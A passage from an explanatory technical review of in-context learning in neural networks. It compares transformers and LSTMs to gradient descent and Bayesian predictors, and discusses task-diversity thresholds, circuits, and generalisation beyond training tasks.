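|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent on all examples | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

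Online gradient descent takes one step for each new example and does not return to earlier ones. The LSTM most resembled this method, and its predictions fitted recent examples better than older ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn roughly this way, while a transformer can look back at the whole prompt.

Online gradient descent would also learn strong and weak modes together. If each step fully corrects the error on the newest example, and the inputs are spread evenly across five dimensions, the method learns on average $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of each mode after five examples. Least squares would have learned every mode completely by then. Rabinowitz's LSTMs could therefore have been running something like online gradient descent on a single-layer model, although they were smaller than Fu and colleagues' LSTM and had easier tasks.

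### Softmax attention and kernels

Most of these results concern linear attention and regression, whereas language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studied a setting closer to language models, using softmax attention for classification. Each prompt contained 100 labelled points on a sphere, divided among five classes whose positions changed from prompt to prompt. The paper showed that a softmax attention layer can carry out one step of kernel gradient descent. This method adjusts a function directly, by adding a smooth bump at each example to raise the score of that example's class nearby. The outer loop sets the width of the bumps.

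The step size in this construction also depends on the prompt and on the point to be classified, and it is smaller when many examples lie close to that point. One-layer softmax transformers trained on the task mostly matched this method, but a few unexpectedly attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

Dragutinović and colleagues removed each feature in turn to see what it contributed. Kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width but a fixed step size was nearly as accurate as the trained transformer, though its predictions were less confident. Adapting the step size helped little when the width was wrong. Softmax attention's main advantage on this task seems to be that it can learn a suitable width.

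The width of the bumps also influences which parts of a curve a learner picks up first. For example, a curve might be the sum of two equally tall waves, one with a single cycle over the interval and one with five. If the bumps have a width (standard deviation) of 0.1 of the interval, one step of kernel gradient descent on many evenly spaced points from this curve captures less than 1% as much of the fast wave as of the slow one. If the width is 0.02, the step captures 83% as much. An ordinary network's bias towards slow waves comes largely from its design, but here the outer loop could strengthen or weaken the bias by changing only the width.

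For a single layer, however, "gradient descent" may be just one of several names for the same calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one gradient step from zero is equivalent to kernel smoothing, in which each example's answer is weighted by the example's similarity to the new input. That description doesn't require the idea of a loss. They argue that the gradient view becomes useful with several layers, where later layers can correct the errors left by earlier ones.

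### The case against for language models

Some researchers soon extended the hypothesis to language models trained on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the supporting experiments had used models trained only on lists of inputs and answers from the same family of tasks as the test. Ordinary text rarely has this form, so in-context learning in language models may depend on other mechanisms.

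Shen and colleagues also compared von Oswald and colleagues' construction with the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B. At that size, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA-7B's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is evidence against the construction as written, though a network could perform the same calculation with dense matrices by storing inputs and answers in a different coordinate system.

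A better argument concerns the order of examples. A gradient step on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its predictions changed with the order. This rules out exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, but not with online methods, which also depend on order. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis. In wider tests on LLaMA-7B, prompting and actual gradient descent also changed the model's output probabilities differently.

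In gradient descent, the change to an early layer depends on what later layers do with its output. During a single pass through a prompt, however, an early layer cannot receive information from later ones. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) tested a variant of gradient descent that respects this restriction. In most layers, the variant's effect on hidden states was closer to that of a prompt than ordinary gradient descent's was, but ordinary gradient descent matched attention patterns better in several middle layers. The changes made by the two versions of gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most data sets. Since two quite different updates can both bear some resemblance to in-context learning, such a resemblance is weak evidence for either mechanism.

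Both papers date from 2023 and studied models much weaker than today's. Later work has not established whether the findings from toy tasks hold for language models. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, still consider it unclear how far the findings about gradient descent extend beyond the specific settings studied.

### A prompt as a change of weights

The work of Dherin and colleagues, introduced earlier, may look like a more general proof, because it covers softmax attention and any prompt. Let $A(x)$ be the output of the attention layer for a token $x$ without the context, and $A(C, x)$ its output with the context $C$. If $W$ is the first weight matrix after attention, the context has the same effect as adding

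$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

to $W$ and leaving the context out. The formula works because $(W + \Delta W)A(x)$ equals $W A(C,x)$.

With single numbers instead of matrices, suppose the weight is 3 and attention outputs 2 without the context and 5 with it. With the context, the next layer receives 3 × 5 = 15. Without it, a weight of 7.5 would give the same result, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. For another token, attention might output 4 without the context and 5 with it, so the equivalent weight would be 15 / 4 = 3.75. The change in weight therefore depends on the token, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all inputs.

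Dherin and colleagues go on to show that, as a prompt grows, the sequence of equivalent weights has the form of gradient descent. They also acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra. Take any sequence of weights in which step $i$ adds an amount $G_i$. One can always define a loss for that step,

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

whose gradient is $-G_i/h$. A gradient step of size $h$ then adds exactly $G_i$. The result holds for networks with random weights and for prompts that contain no task, and it would hold even if every update made the predictions worse.

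Saying that a network descends a loss normally implies more than this. The loss should measure error on the task, and we should be able to specify it before seeing the updates. The same loss should also account for many steps and many inputs. Such a claim can turn out to be false, for example if gradient descent would lag in low-variance directions and the network does not.

Dherin and colleagues provide some evidence of the stronger kind, but for simple tasks. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, their updates reduce to one gradient step on the least-squares loss. They also compared the equivalent weight changes in a transformer trained on linear regression with those from fine-tuning it on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced test error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer transformer, a single fixed weight change, fitted to enough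 other inputs, could approximate the effect of a prompt on new inputs.

Deciding which part of a network is the learner is also difficult. Mittal and colleagues describe in-context learning as two functions, one that extracts information from the examples and another that uses it to answer a query. They note that this division is not unique, because the second function could always do what the first does. They suggest assigning to the learner only what does not depend on the query. By that convention, Dherin and colleagues' exact weight changes are not purely a product of learning, since each depends on the token being processed.

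Another test of the relationship is whether gradient descent can imitate prompting. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) used a method like MAML on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The outer loop looked for starting weights from which one gradient step on a passage would let the model answer questions as if the passage were in its prompt. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, the original model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% after a gradient step on it. Meta-training raised accuracy after the gradient step to 58.6%, or to 72.0% when the step updated a small set of added weights instead of the full model.

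The improvement was also specific to the training data. Meta-training on Wikipedia text raised SQuAD accuracy after a gradient step by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues think longer and more varied meta-training might generalise better. A gradient step on this model's own weights is still a poor substitute for a prompt, and an outer loop designed to make the two equivalent closed only part of the gap. The experiment does not test whether the model runs gradient descent on a smaller model held in its activations. To test that in a language model, researchers would first have to find the smaller model and the loss it is supposed to reduce.

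## When does training produce a network that learns in context?

The outer loop is ordinary gradient descent, so it too produces some abilities before others. To find the order, Rabinowitz repeated the copying and probing on LSTMs at different stages of outer-loop training. On curves, the LSTMs learned to handle slow waves before fast ones. On the reward task, interference between contexts was strong at first and faded as outer-loop training went on. Both patterns resemble those of an ordinary learner on a single task.

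In linear regression, the order was reversed. Partly trained LSTMs estimated weak modes better than strong ones, whereas an ordinary learner learns strong modes first. Rabinowitz does not explain the reversal. Perhaps the outputs of a partly trained LSTM level off too early, which would shrink its estimates of strong modes more than those of weak ones. Rabinowitz suggests such saturation as one reason why even fully trained LSTMs underestimate unusually strong modes.

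Rabinowitz saw no reason to expect a general rule, because the outer loop and an ordinary learner solve different problems. An ordinary learner only has to store the number 2 to learn $y = 2x$. A network that can learn any task of the form $y = wx$ from examples has to compute something like $\sum_i x_i y_i / \sum_i x_i^2$, which means multiplying and dividing its inputs. The order in which gradient descent builds such a calculation need not match the order in which it fits a single matrix.

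*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes another way that learning can happen in stages, in a theory where tasks lie in low-dimensional subspaces. The outer loop first learns the structure the tasks share, then learns their distinct parts much faster. Other researchers have asked whether the outer loop produces a general learner at all.

### Two solutions to the same training tasks

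Suppose that every training episode uses one of $K$ tasks, $w_1, \dots, w_K$, which the experimenter drew at random from a wider population before training began. A network could then predict well in two ways. The memorising predictor works out which of the $K$ tasks is present and recalls its solution:

$$M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(w_k \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid w_k, x_{<t})$$

The generalising predictor estimates the task from the context, treating every task in the population as possible:

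$$G(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \int p(w \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid w, x_{<t})\,dw$$

Both apply Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. The first's prior covers only the training tasks, while the second's covers the whole population.

Suppose the outer loop trains on only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, drawn from a population in which every bias is equally likely. If a new coin with a bias of 0.6 then lands heads 60 times in 100 flips, the memorising predictor will assign almost all its probability to the 0.8 coin, and so will give heads a probability of 0.80 on the next flip. The generalising predictor will give (60+1)/(100+2), or about 0.60.

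For linear regression with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the two predictors estimate the task as

$$\hat{w}_M = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k w_k, \quad \pi_k \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_k^\top x_i)^2\Big)$$

$$\hat{w}_G = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The first is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The second is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ lists their answers, and the population of tasks follows a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction.

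The argument that links average loss to Bayes' rule implies that the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, because its prior matches the tasks that the outer loop actually uses. A network that can solve new tasks must therefore have failed to minimise its training loss, yet such networks are common.

### Which data favour in-context learning

Early work concentrated on the training data. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that transformers learn in context most readily when the data have some of the properties of natural language. In such data, items come in bursts, so one that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. There are also many classes, most of them rare, and the items within a class vary. Without these properties, the networks tended to rely on in-weight learning. This makes sense, because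 a burst puts the answer in the context, and a network that seldom sees a class is slow to store its label in its weights.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks. They trained eight-layer transformers on 128 million sequences from noisy linear tasks with eight inputs, and gave them up to 16 examples of each task. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased further, they moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor does.

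To look for a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and added sequences for each. With up to 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the transformers towards the memorising predictor, while with 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768) or more it moved them towards ridge regression. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the threshold, and adding layers or widening the network raised it. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was roughly 2,900 tasks.

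In-context learning can also disappear after it has emerged. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by one to be labelled. Three of the eight showed the same character as the final image, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also solve the task by storing the labels in its weights.

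Singh and colleagues tested in-context learning by giving two characters new labels that held only within the sequence, and tested in-weight learning separately by removing the matching character from the context. In-context learning rose first, then declined as in-weight learning slowly improved, while the training loss fell throughout. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million training steps. The 2022 experiments had stopped after 500,000, too early for this decline to appear with the data that most favoured in-context learning.

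Increasing the number of characters slowed the decline, as did a moderate skew in how often each character appeared. With an extreme skew, in-context learning never emerged. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the decline altogether. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that weight decay favours general solutions.

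### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues tried to explain both the threshold and the fading with one formula (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). They trained transformers in three settings: estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws, linear regression, and classifying items using labels given in the context. In each, they varied the number of training tasks and the length of training, and measured how far the network's predictions were from those of the two ideal predictors. The network behaved like one or the other except in a transitional zone.

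They then modelled the network's predictions as a weighted average of the two:

$$h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}\,M + \frac{1}{1+e^{\eta}}\,G$$

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\big)$$

$N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. $C_M$ and $C_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each complexity from the compressed size of a program for the predictor and the data it needs. Only the memorising predictor's complexity grows with $K$, because it has to store every task.

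Early in training, $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the simpler generalising predictor has most of the weight. As training continues, the difference in loss counts for more and the memorising predictor takes over. The two have equal weight when

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(C_M^\beta - C_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More tasks delay fading by making memorisation more complex and by reducing its advantage in loss. The exponent magnifies the delay. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time to fading. Wurgaft and colleagues found that this time grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts, though the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

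Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to part of the data from 11 training runs in each setting. The resulting averages closely matched the transformers' outputs, including in conditions left out of the fit. In linear regression, the averages explained 97% of the variance. The fitted penalty on complexity was smaller in wider networks, which also memorised more.

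On this account, a task-diversity threshold may just be the point beyond which in-context learning takes longer to fade than anyone has trained a network. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards the memorising predictor, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had concluded. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that when the two predictors become almost identical, the time in-context learning takes to fade could approach infinity.

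A close fit to the outputs does not show that the network contains two separate predictors and averages them. The fit also covers only sequences from the training tasks, while fading matters mostly for new tasks. The size of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard something is for a transformer to implement.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, did without fitted parameters. They studied the urn setting in the form of documents, where each of $K$ topics gives every word in a vocabulary of $V$ words a fixed probability. A learner has to estimate about $KV$ numbers to know all the topics. Once a corpus contains many more words than that, an ideal learner's loss per word exceeds the memorising predictor's by about

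$$\frac{KV}{2 \times \text{number of words in the corpus}}$$

The generalising predictor only counts the words in the current document and adds one to each count. Apart from a final rescaling, this rule is linear in the counts, so a learner can find it by estimating $V^2$ numbers, regardless of the number of topics. With $V = 32$ words and $K = 512$ topics, $V^2$ is 1,024 and $KV$ is 16,384, so the counting rule should appear first. When Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on corpora of different sizes, in-context learning appeared and was replaced at the predicted scales.

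This solves much of the puzzle. The memorising predictor has the lowest training loss, but only a learner that already knows the training tasks can use it. An ideal learner that knew only the population would start as the generalising predictor and approach the memorising one as it learned the tasks from the corpus. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that fading is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something limits the network or its training. But they varied the amount of data, and leave open how the change happens during a single training run.

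They also object to the word "memorising", because the predictor stores the $K$ topics and not the documents in the corpus. It works on any new document about a familiar topic and fails only on new topics.

### Four strategies and their circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined what happens inside the network, which weighted averages and parameter counts do not reveal. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains with ten states each. Each chain is fully described by a table of transition probabilities between states.

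Networks trained on sequences from a set of Markov chains learned four strategies, which differed in whether the network memorised or generalised and whether it used the frequencies of single states or of pairs. Given the context A B A B A, a network that generalises from single states will favour A, the most common state, while one that generalises from pairs will predict B, because B has followed A every time. A memorising network uses either kind of frequency to identify which training chain produced the sequence, then recalls that chain's transition probabilities.

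To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each strategy.

| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and a feedforward layer turns the average into a prediction |
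| Memorise, using single states | The first attention layer computes the same average, and the feedforward layers combine it with the current state to recall stored transitions |
| Generalise from pairs | The first attention layer marks each state with the one before it, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed |
| Memorise, using pairs | The first attention layer and a feedforward layer encode each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and another feedforward layer uses the average and the current state to recall stored transitions |

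The circuit that generalises from pairs is an induction head, which other researchers had already found in language models. In the circuit that memorises from pairs, the averaged code, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, labels the chain. When they took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain. This is good evidence that the vector determines which chain the later layers recall.

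Nearly all the networks started by generalising from single states. Those trained on few chains went on to memorise, while those trained on more than about 94, a threshold the paper calls $K_1^*$, abruptly formed an induction head and could predict unfamiliar chains.

The abruptness has a cause similar to the one in deep linear networks. An induction head needs one layer to mark each state with its predecessor and another to search for matching marks. Neither is much use without the other, so the loss hardly changes while both are weak. Gibson and colleagues showed in a simplified transformer that small statistical regularities in the sequences slowly strengthen both parts. Once the parts are strong enough to work together, the loss drops sharply.

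The time this takes does not depend on the number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer when there are more of them. Gibson and colleagues therefore explain $K_1^*$ as the outcome of a race between the two. Suppose the network's output is a mixture $\vartheta a + (1-\vartheta)b$ of two circuits' predictions. Training increases the share of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and each circuit's learning signal is multiplied by its share. An early lead therefore tends to grow, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

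They tested this by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the formation of the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled $K_1^*$. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of the chain in its input, raised $K_1^*$ about tenfold. Near the threshold, some networks formed an induction head early and others had not formed one when training stopped, though they differed only in their random starting weights.

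Above $K_1^*$, the network may still switch from the induction head to memorisation later in training. The time before this switch grew with $K$, roughly in proportion to $1/(K_2^* - K)^2$, where $K_2^*$ is about 7,000. By this rule, the switch takes 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Above $K_2^*$, the network should never memorise.

Gibson and colleagues attribute this second threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into transition probabilities cut the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs barely changed it. The bottleneck therefore seems to be recalling the chains rather than telling them apart.

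The evidence for $K_2^*$ is less direct than for $K_1^*$, because no experiment can show that a network will never memorise. The value of 7,000 comes from extrapolating the waiting times, while extrapolating from the fraction of chains memorised gives about 5,000. Still, two thresholds would explain why some researchers have described a race and others a limit on capacity. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks more like a capacity limit, since it was higher in larger networks. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that fading is inevitable, but a capacity limit is one of the exceptions they allow.

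### Is generalisation just unfinished memorisation?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation that does not involve competing circuits. They studied kernel machines, which learn with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, much like very wide networks whose kernel hardly changes during training. Kernel machines therefore cannot develop new internal features, let alone an induction head. The machines still learned to generalise on the linear regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues, and later began to memorise.

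The machine learned simple statistics before complex ones, as ordinary networks do on images and text. It first predicted with the average of all the training tasks. It then learned to use the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ over the examples in the context, which gives a rough estimate of any task, familiar or new. Apart from a correction for the average task, one gradient step from zero produces the same estimate. The machine needed far more data to learn the finer statistics of the training tasks, which pulled its estimates towards the nearest one.

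If this is right, the generalising predictor is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, and a network generalises because it has not finished learning its training tasks. The approximation can be poor. With $L$ examples and $d$ inputs, the simplified version recovers on average a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of a new task, or only 64% for 16 examples and eight inputs.

The theory also implies that the number of training tasks matters only through its effect on how closely their statistics resemble those of the population, here a bell curve. Turnbull and Simon made a pool of four tasks in three dimensions with an average of zero and the same variance in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed features, trained on these tasks, solved new ones almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion training sequences.

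They also tested 12-layer transformers, which do develop features. Each transformer trained on a pool of 256 tasks. The pools had the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Transformers trained on an ordinary random pool generalised and then memorised. Reducing the pool's excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorisation, and when the excess kurtosis was removed, the transformers kept generalising until training ended. The number of tasks cannot explain the difference, since it was the same for every pool.

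This is strong evidence that transformers memorise through the finer statistics of their training tasks, at least in linear regression. It does not rule out separate circuits, because Turnbull and Simon describe which functions a network learns first, while Gibson and colleagues describe how a network computes them. Both accounts could be right. But the kernel machines show that in-context learning can fade in a system without competing circuits.

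### Similar losses, different learners

Whichever explanation is right, the training loss is a poor guide to what kind of inner learner a network contains. In the two-coin example, the generalising predictor's expected log loss at the hundredth flip of a training coin is only about 0.005 higher than the memorising predictor's (using natural logarithms). On the new coin with a bias of 0.6, the memorising predictor's loss is about 0.1 higher, a difference about 20 times as large. Someone who looked only at the training loss might not notice when one predictor replaced the other.

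The same applies to checkpoints from a single run. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, a later checkpoot had a lower training loss than an earlier one but was worse at using new labels from the context. An experimenter can't detect this change from training loss, the usual measure, and has to test each checkpoint on tasks that its training did not include.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found larger and more erratic changes in language models trained on ordinary text. They tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models, on prompts where a superficial pattern pointed to the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contained sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens,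 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

In another test, the examples in the prompt had reversed labels, so that "negative" meant a favourable film review. Checkpoints differed in whether they followed the examples or kept to the usual meaning, which is close to the contrast between in-context and in-weight learning. Meanwhile, the training loss and the scores on standard tests remained stable. One more training step barely changed the results, so step-to-step noise did not cause the variation between checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced this variation but did not remove it.

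Unlike the fading in small transformers, these swings kept reversing. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which prevails, but they did not trace the circuits. Checkpoints also switched on some tasks without switching on others. On reversed labels, their scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43. A language model may therefore contain many inner learners that appear and disappear separately.

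The choice of checkpoint can still affect what later training achieves. Wen and colleagues picked one OLMo 3 checkpoint that did well across their tests and another, 400 billion tokens later, that did badly. After the same further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

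## What happens on tasks unlike those in training?

A network that memorises its training tasks fails on new ones, even when they come from the same population. A network that generalises can handle those, but it may still fail on a task from outside the population, however many examples it receives. By contrast, an ordinary learner with enough data, hidden units and training steps will usually fit an unfamiliar target eventually, although the target's weak modes or fast waves may take a long time to learn.

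The difference follows from Bayes' rule, under which enough data can outweigh a small prior probability but not a prior probability of zero. Suppose the outer loop used only coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6, all equally likely, and a new coin lands heads 90% of the time. An ideal learner's estimate would approach 0.6 but never exceed it, and further flips would only make the learner more certain. An ordinary learner that adjusts a single number by gradient descent would reach 0.9.

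A wrong prior does less damage if it excludes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network trained on many noisy linear tasks can learn how much weight to give its examples. Suppose each task is to estimate one unknown number with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in training had variance 4. After $t$ observations, the best estimate is $t/(t+4)$ times their average. If a new task has no noise, a single observation reveals the answer, but a learner that still uses this formula will estimate only 20% of the true value after one observation, 56% after five and 96% after 100.

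Real networks only approximate ideal learners, so whether they fail in the same way is a question for experiments.

### Strong modes and missing frequencies

Rabinowitz gave the LSTMs linear tasks with modes stronger than 95% of those in the training tasks. The stronger the mode, the smaller the fraction of it that the LSTMs learned. Unusually weak modes did not cause this problem. When the training strengths were spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the LSTMs learned modes weaker than the minimum as quickly and as well as those within the range.

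One possible cause is saturation. Each LSTM cell's output lies between −1 and 1, and the prediction is a weighted sum of 64 such outputs, so the weights limit the size of the prediction. Another is a learned prior, since a network trained on few strong modes might give less weight to evidence for them. Rabinowitz also trained LSTMs on matrices with entries ten times larger. The point at which they began to fall short rose by roughly the same factor, so the limit depends on the training tasks and isn't fixed by the architecture. Both causes are consistent with this result, because the outer loop could have enlarged the output weights, changed the prior, or both.

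With a Gaussian prior, the ideal learner learns the same fraction of a mode however strong the mode is. The LSTMs' shortfall therefore departs from Bayesian inference, which makes saturation the more likely cause. Their success with very weak modes also departs from it, because an ideal learner whose prior excluded strengths below a minimum would never infer one that weak, however clear the evidence.

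Rabinowitz trained an LSTM only on curves made of waves with frequencies 3, 4 and 5. It learned those three together, as usual, but when a curve also contained slower waves, it did not fit the slower waves at all. An ordinary network would have learned them first. A learned prior explains this better than saturation does, because slow waves were absent from every training episode, whereas a ceiling on the output would flatten the whole curve rather than remove particular frequencies.

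### When transformers go beyond their training tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how varied the training tasks must be before a transformer can solve tasks outside their range. Each task was a linear rule whose ten weights formed a vector of length 1. The training vectors all lay within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. They trained twelve ten-layer transformers, with angles from 15° to 180° (every possible direction), and tested them on tasks at all angles, with 50 examples in each prompt.

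Transformers trained on angles below about 120° did well only within their training range. Those trained on wider ranges did about equally well everywhere, including on arrows almost opposite the fixed direction. An ideal learner with the same prior could not have done well outside the training range. If its prior stopped at 120° and the true task lay at 175°, it would settle on a task at the edge of the range, 55° away, with a squared error of about 0.85. Goddard and colleagues put the dividing line between good and poor generalisation at about 0.01 of the largest possible error, which is 4.

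The transformers could do this because they did not learn their prior exactly. Above the threshold, they behaved much like least squares, which works for any linear task, including ones absent from training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* supports this with a proof that diverse training can leave a transformer with negligible error on a task that had zero probability in training.

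The result is less dramatic than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a range of 120° already contains about 94% of all possible tasks. However, Goddard and colleagues found a similar threshold in three dimensions, where the same range contains only 75%, so coverage alone does not explain the threshold. The number of layers did not affect the threshold. Noise in the answers raised it to about 135°, the same as for a classification task. When the target was a small nonlinear network, the threshold was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the network's weights.

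Training on a narrow range of tasks also had an advantage. On familiar tasks with few examples, the specialised transformers beat least squares because their training had already roughly narrowed down the answer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a proof by Azizian and Hasan that choosing training tasks involves this kind of trade-off between needing few examples and coping with a change of tasks.

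These tasks all had the same linear form, and other kinds of change are harder. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier experiments where transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks, or when the relationship between inputs and answers changed. They suspect that too little variety in the training inputs explains some of the failures. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng and Lin (2026) analysed changes in the inputs and found cases where a transformer does no better than random guessing.

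Given examples from an unfamiliar class of functions, a transformer may fit them with the best function from a class it was trained on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that a GPT-2 model behaved as though it were doing this. On this account, a network trained only on straight lines would fit a parabola with the best straight line. An unfamiliar task may still be solvable in parts. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show that if someone breaks a new task into a series of familiar subtasks, a model does not have to recognise the task as a whole, although the errors from each step add up.

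### How closely must the tasks match?

Unfamiliarity is usually a matter of degree. For example, training may include every direction but some more often than others. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that the loss of accuracy grows at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions of tasks, which is roughly how far one would have to move the tasks in one distribution to turn it into the other. The bound is a worst case, and it is the same for harmful and harmless changes of equal distance.

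Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for a simplified linear-attention model on regression tasks with many dimensions. Let $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ be the covariance matrices of the tasks, which record how much the tasks vary in each direction. The part of the error that depends on the match between them is

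$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K})$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ gives the most weight to directions in which the training tasks varied least. It also takes account of the noise, the length of the prompt and the number of training tasks.

Replacing $\mathcal{K}$ with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ gives a cruder measure that is easy to compute by hand. Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.6 in one direction and 0.4 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If they vary only in the first direction, with the same total variance of 2, it falls to 0.625, and if they vary only in the second, it rises to 2.5. A network can therefore do better on a narrow set of test tasks than on its training distribution, if the test tasks vary in a direction in which the training tasks varied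 a lot.

Letey and colleagues tested whether the formula applies beyond the simplified model by training two-layer softmax transformers on 20-dimensional tasks and varying the test tasks. Across the test distributions, their measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the error. The cruder measure's correlation was 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from knowing which directions were rare in training. All the test distributions varied along the same axes as the training tasks, and the experiment covered only linear regression.

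The formula also gives an exception to the common advice to train on as many different tasks as possible. When the test tasks lay in directions that were weak in training, adding more distinct training tasks could increase the error, probably because the network learned the training distribution more precisely, including how little those directions usually matter. With few distinct tasks, concentrating training on the strongest directions and learning them well could also work better than training on exactly the test distribution, though this advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew.

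### Acting when the probabilities are unknown

A meta-learner that takes actions has another weakness, even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Economists distinguish risk, where one knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where one does not. A Bayes-optimal agent treats all uncertainty as risk, so in an unfamiliar situation it still acts as though its prior were correct.

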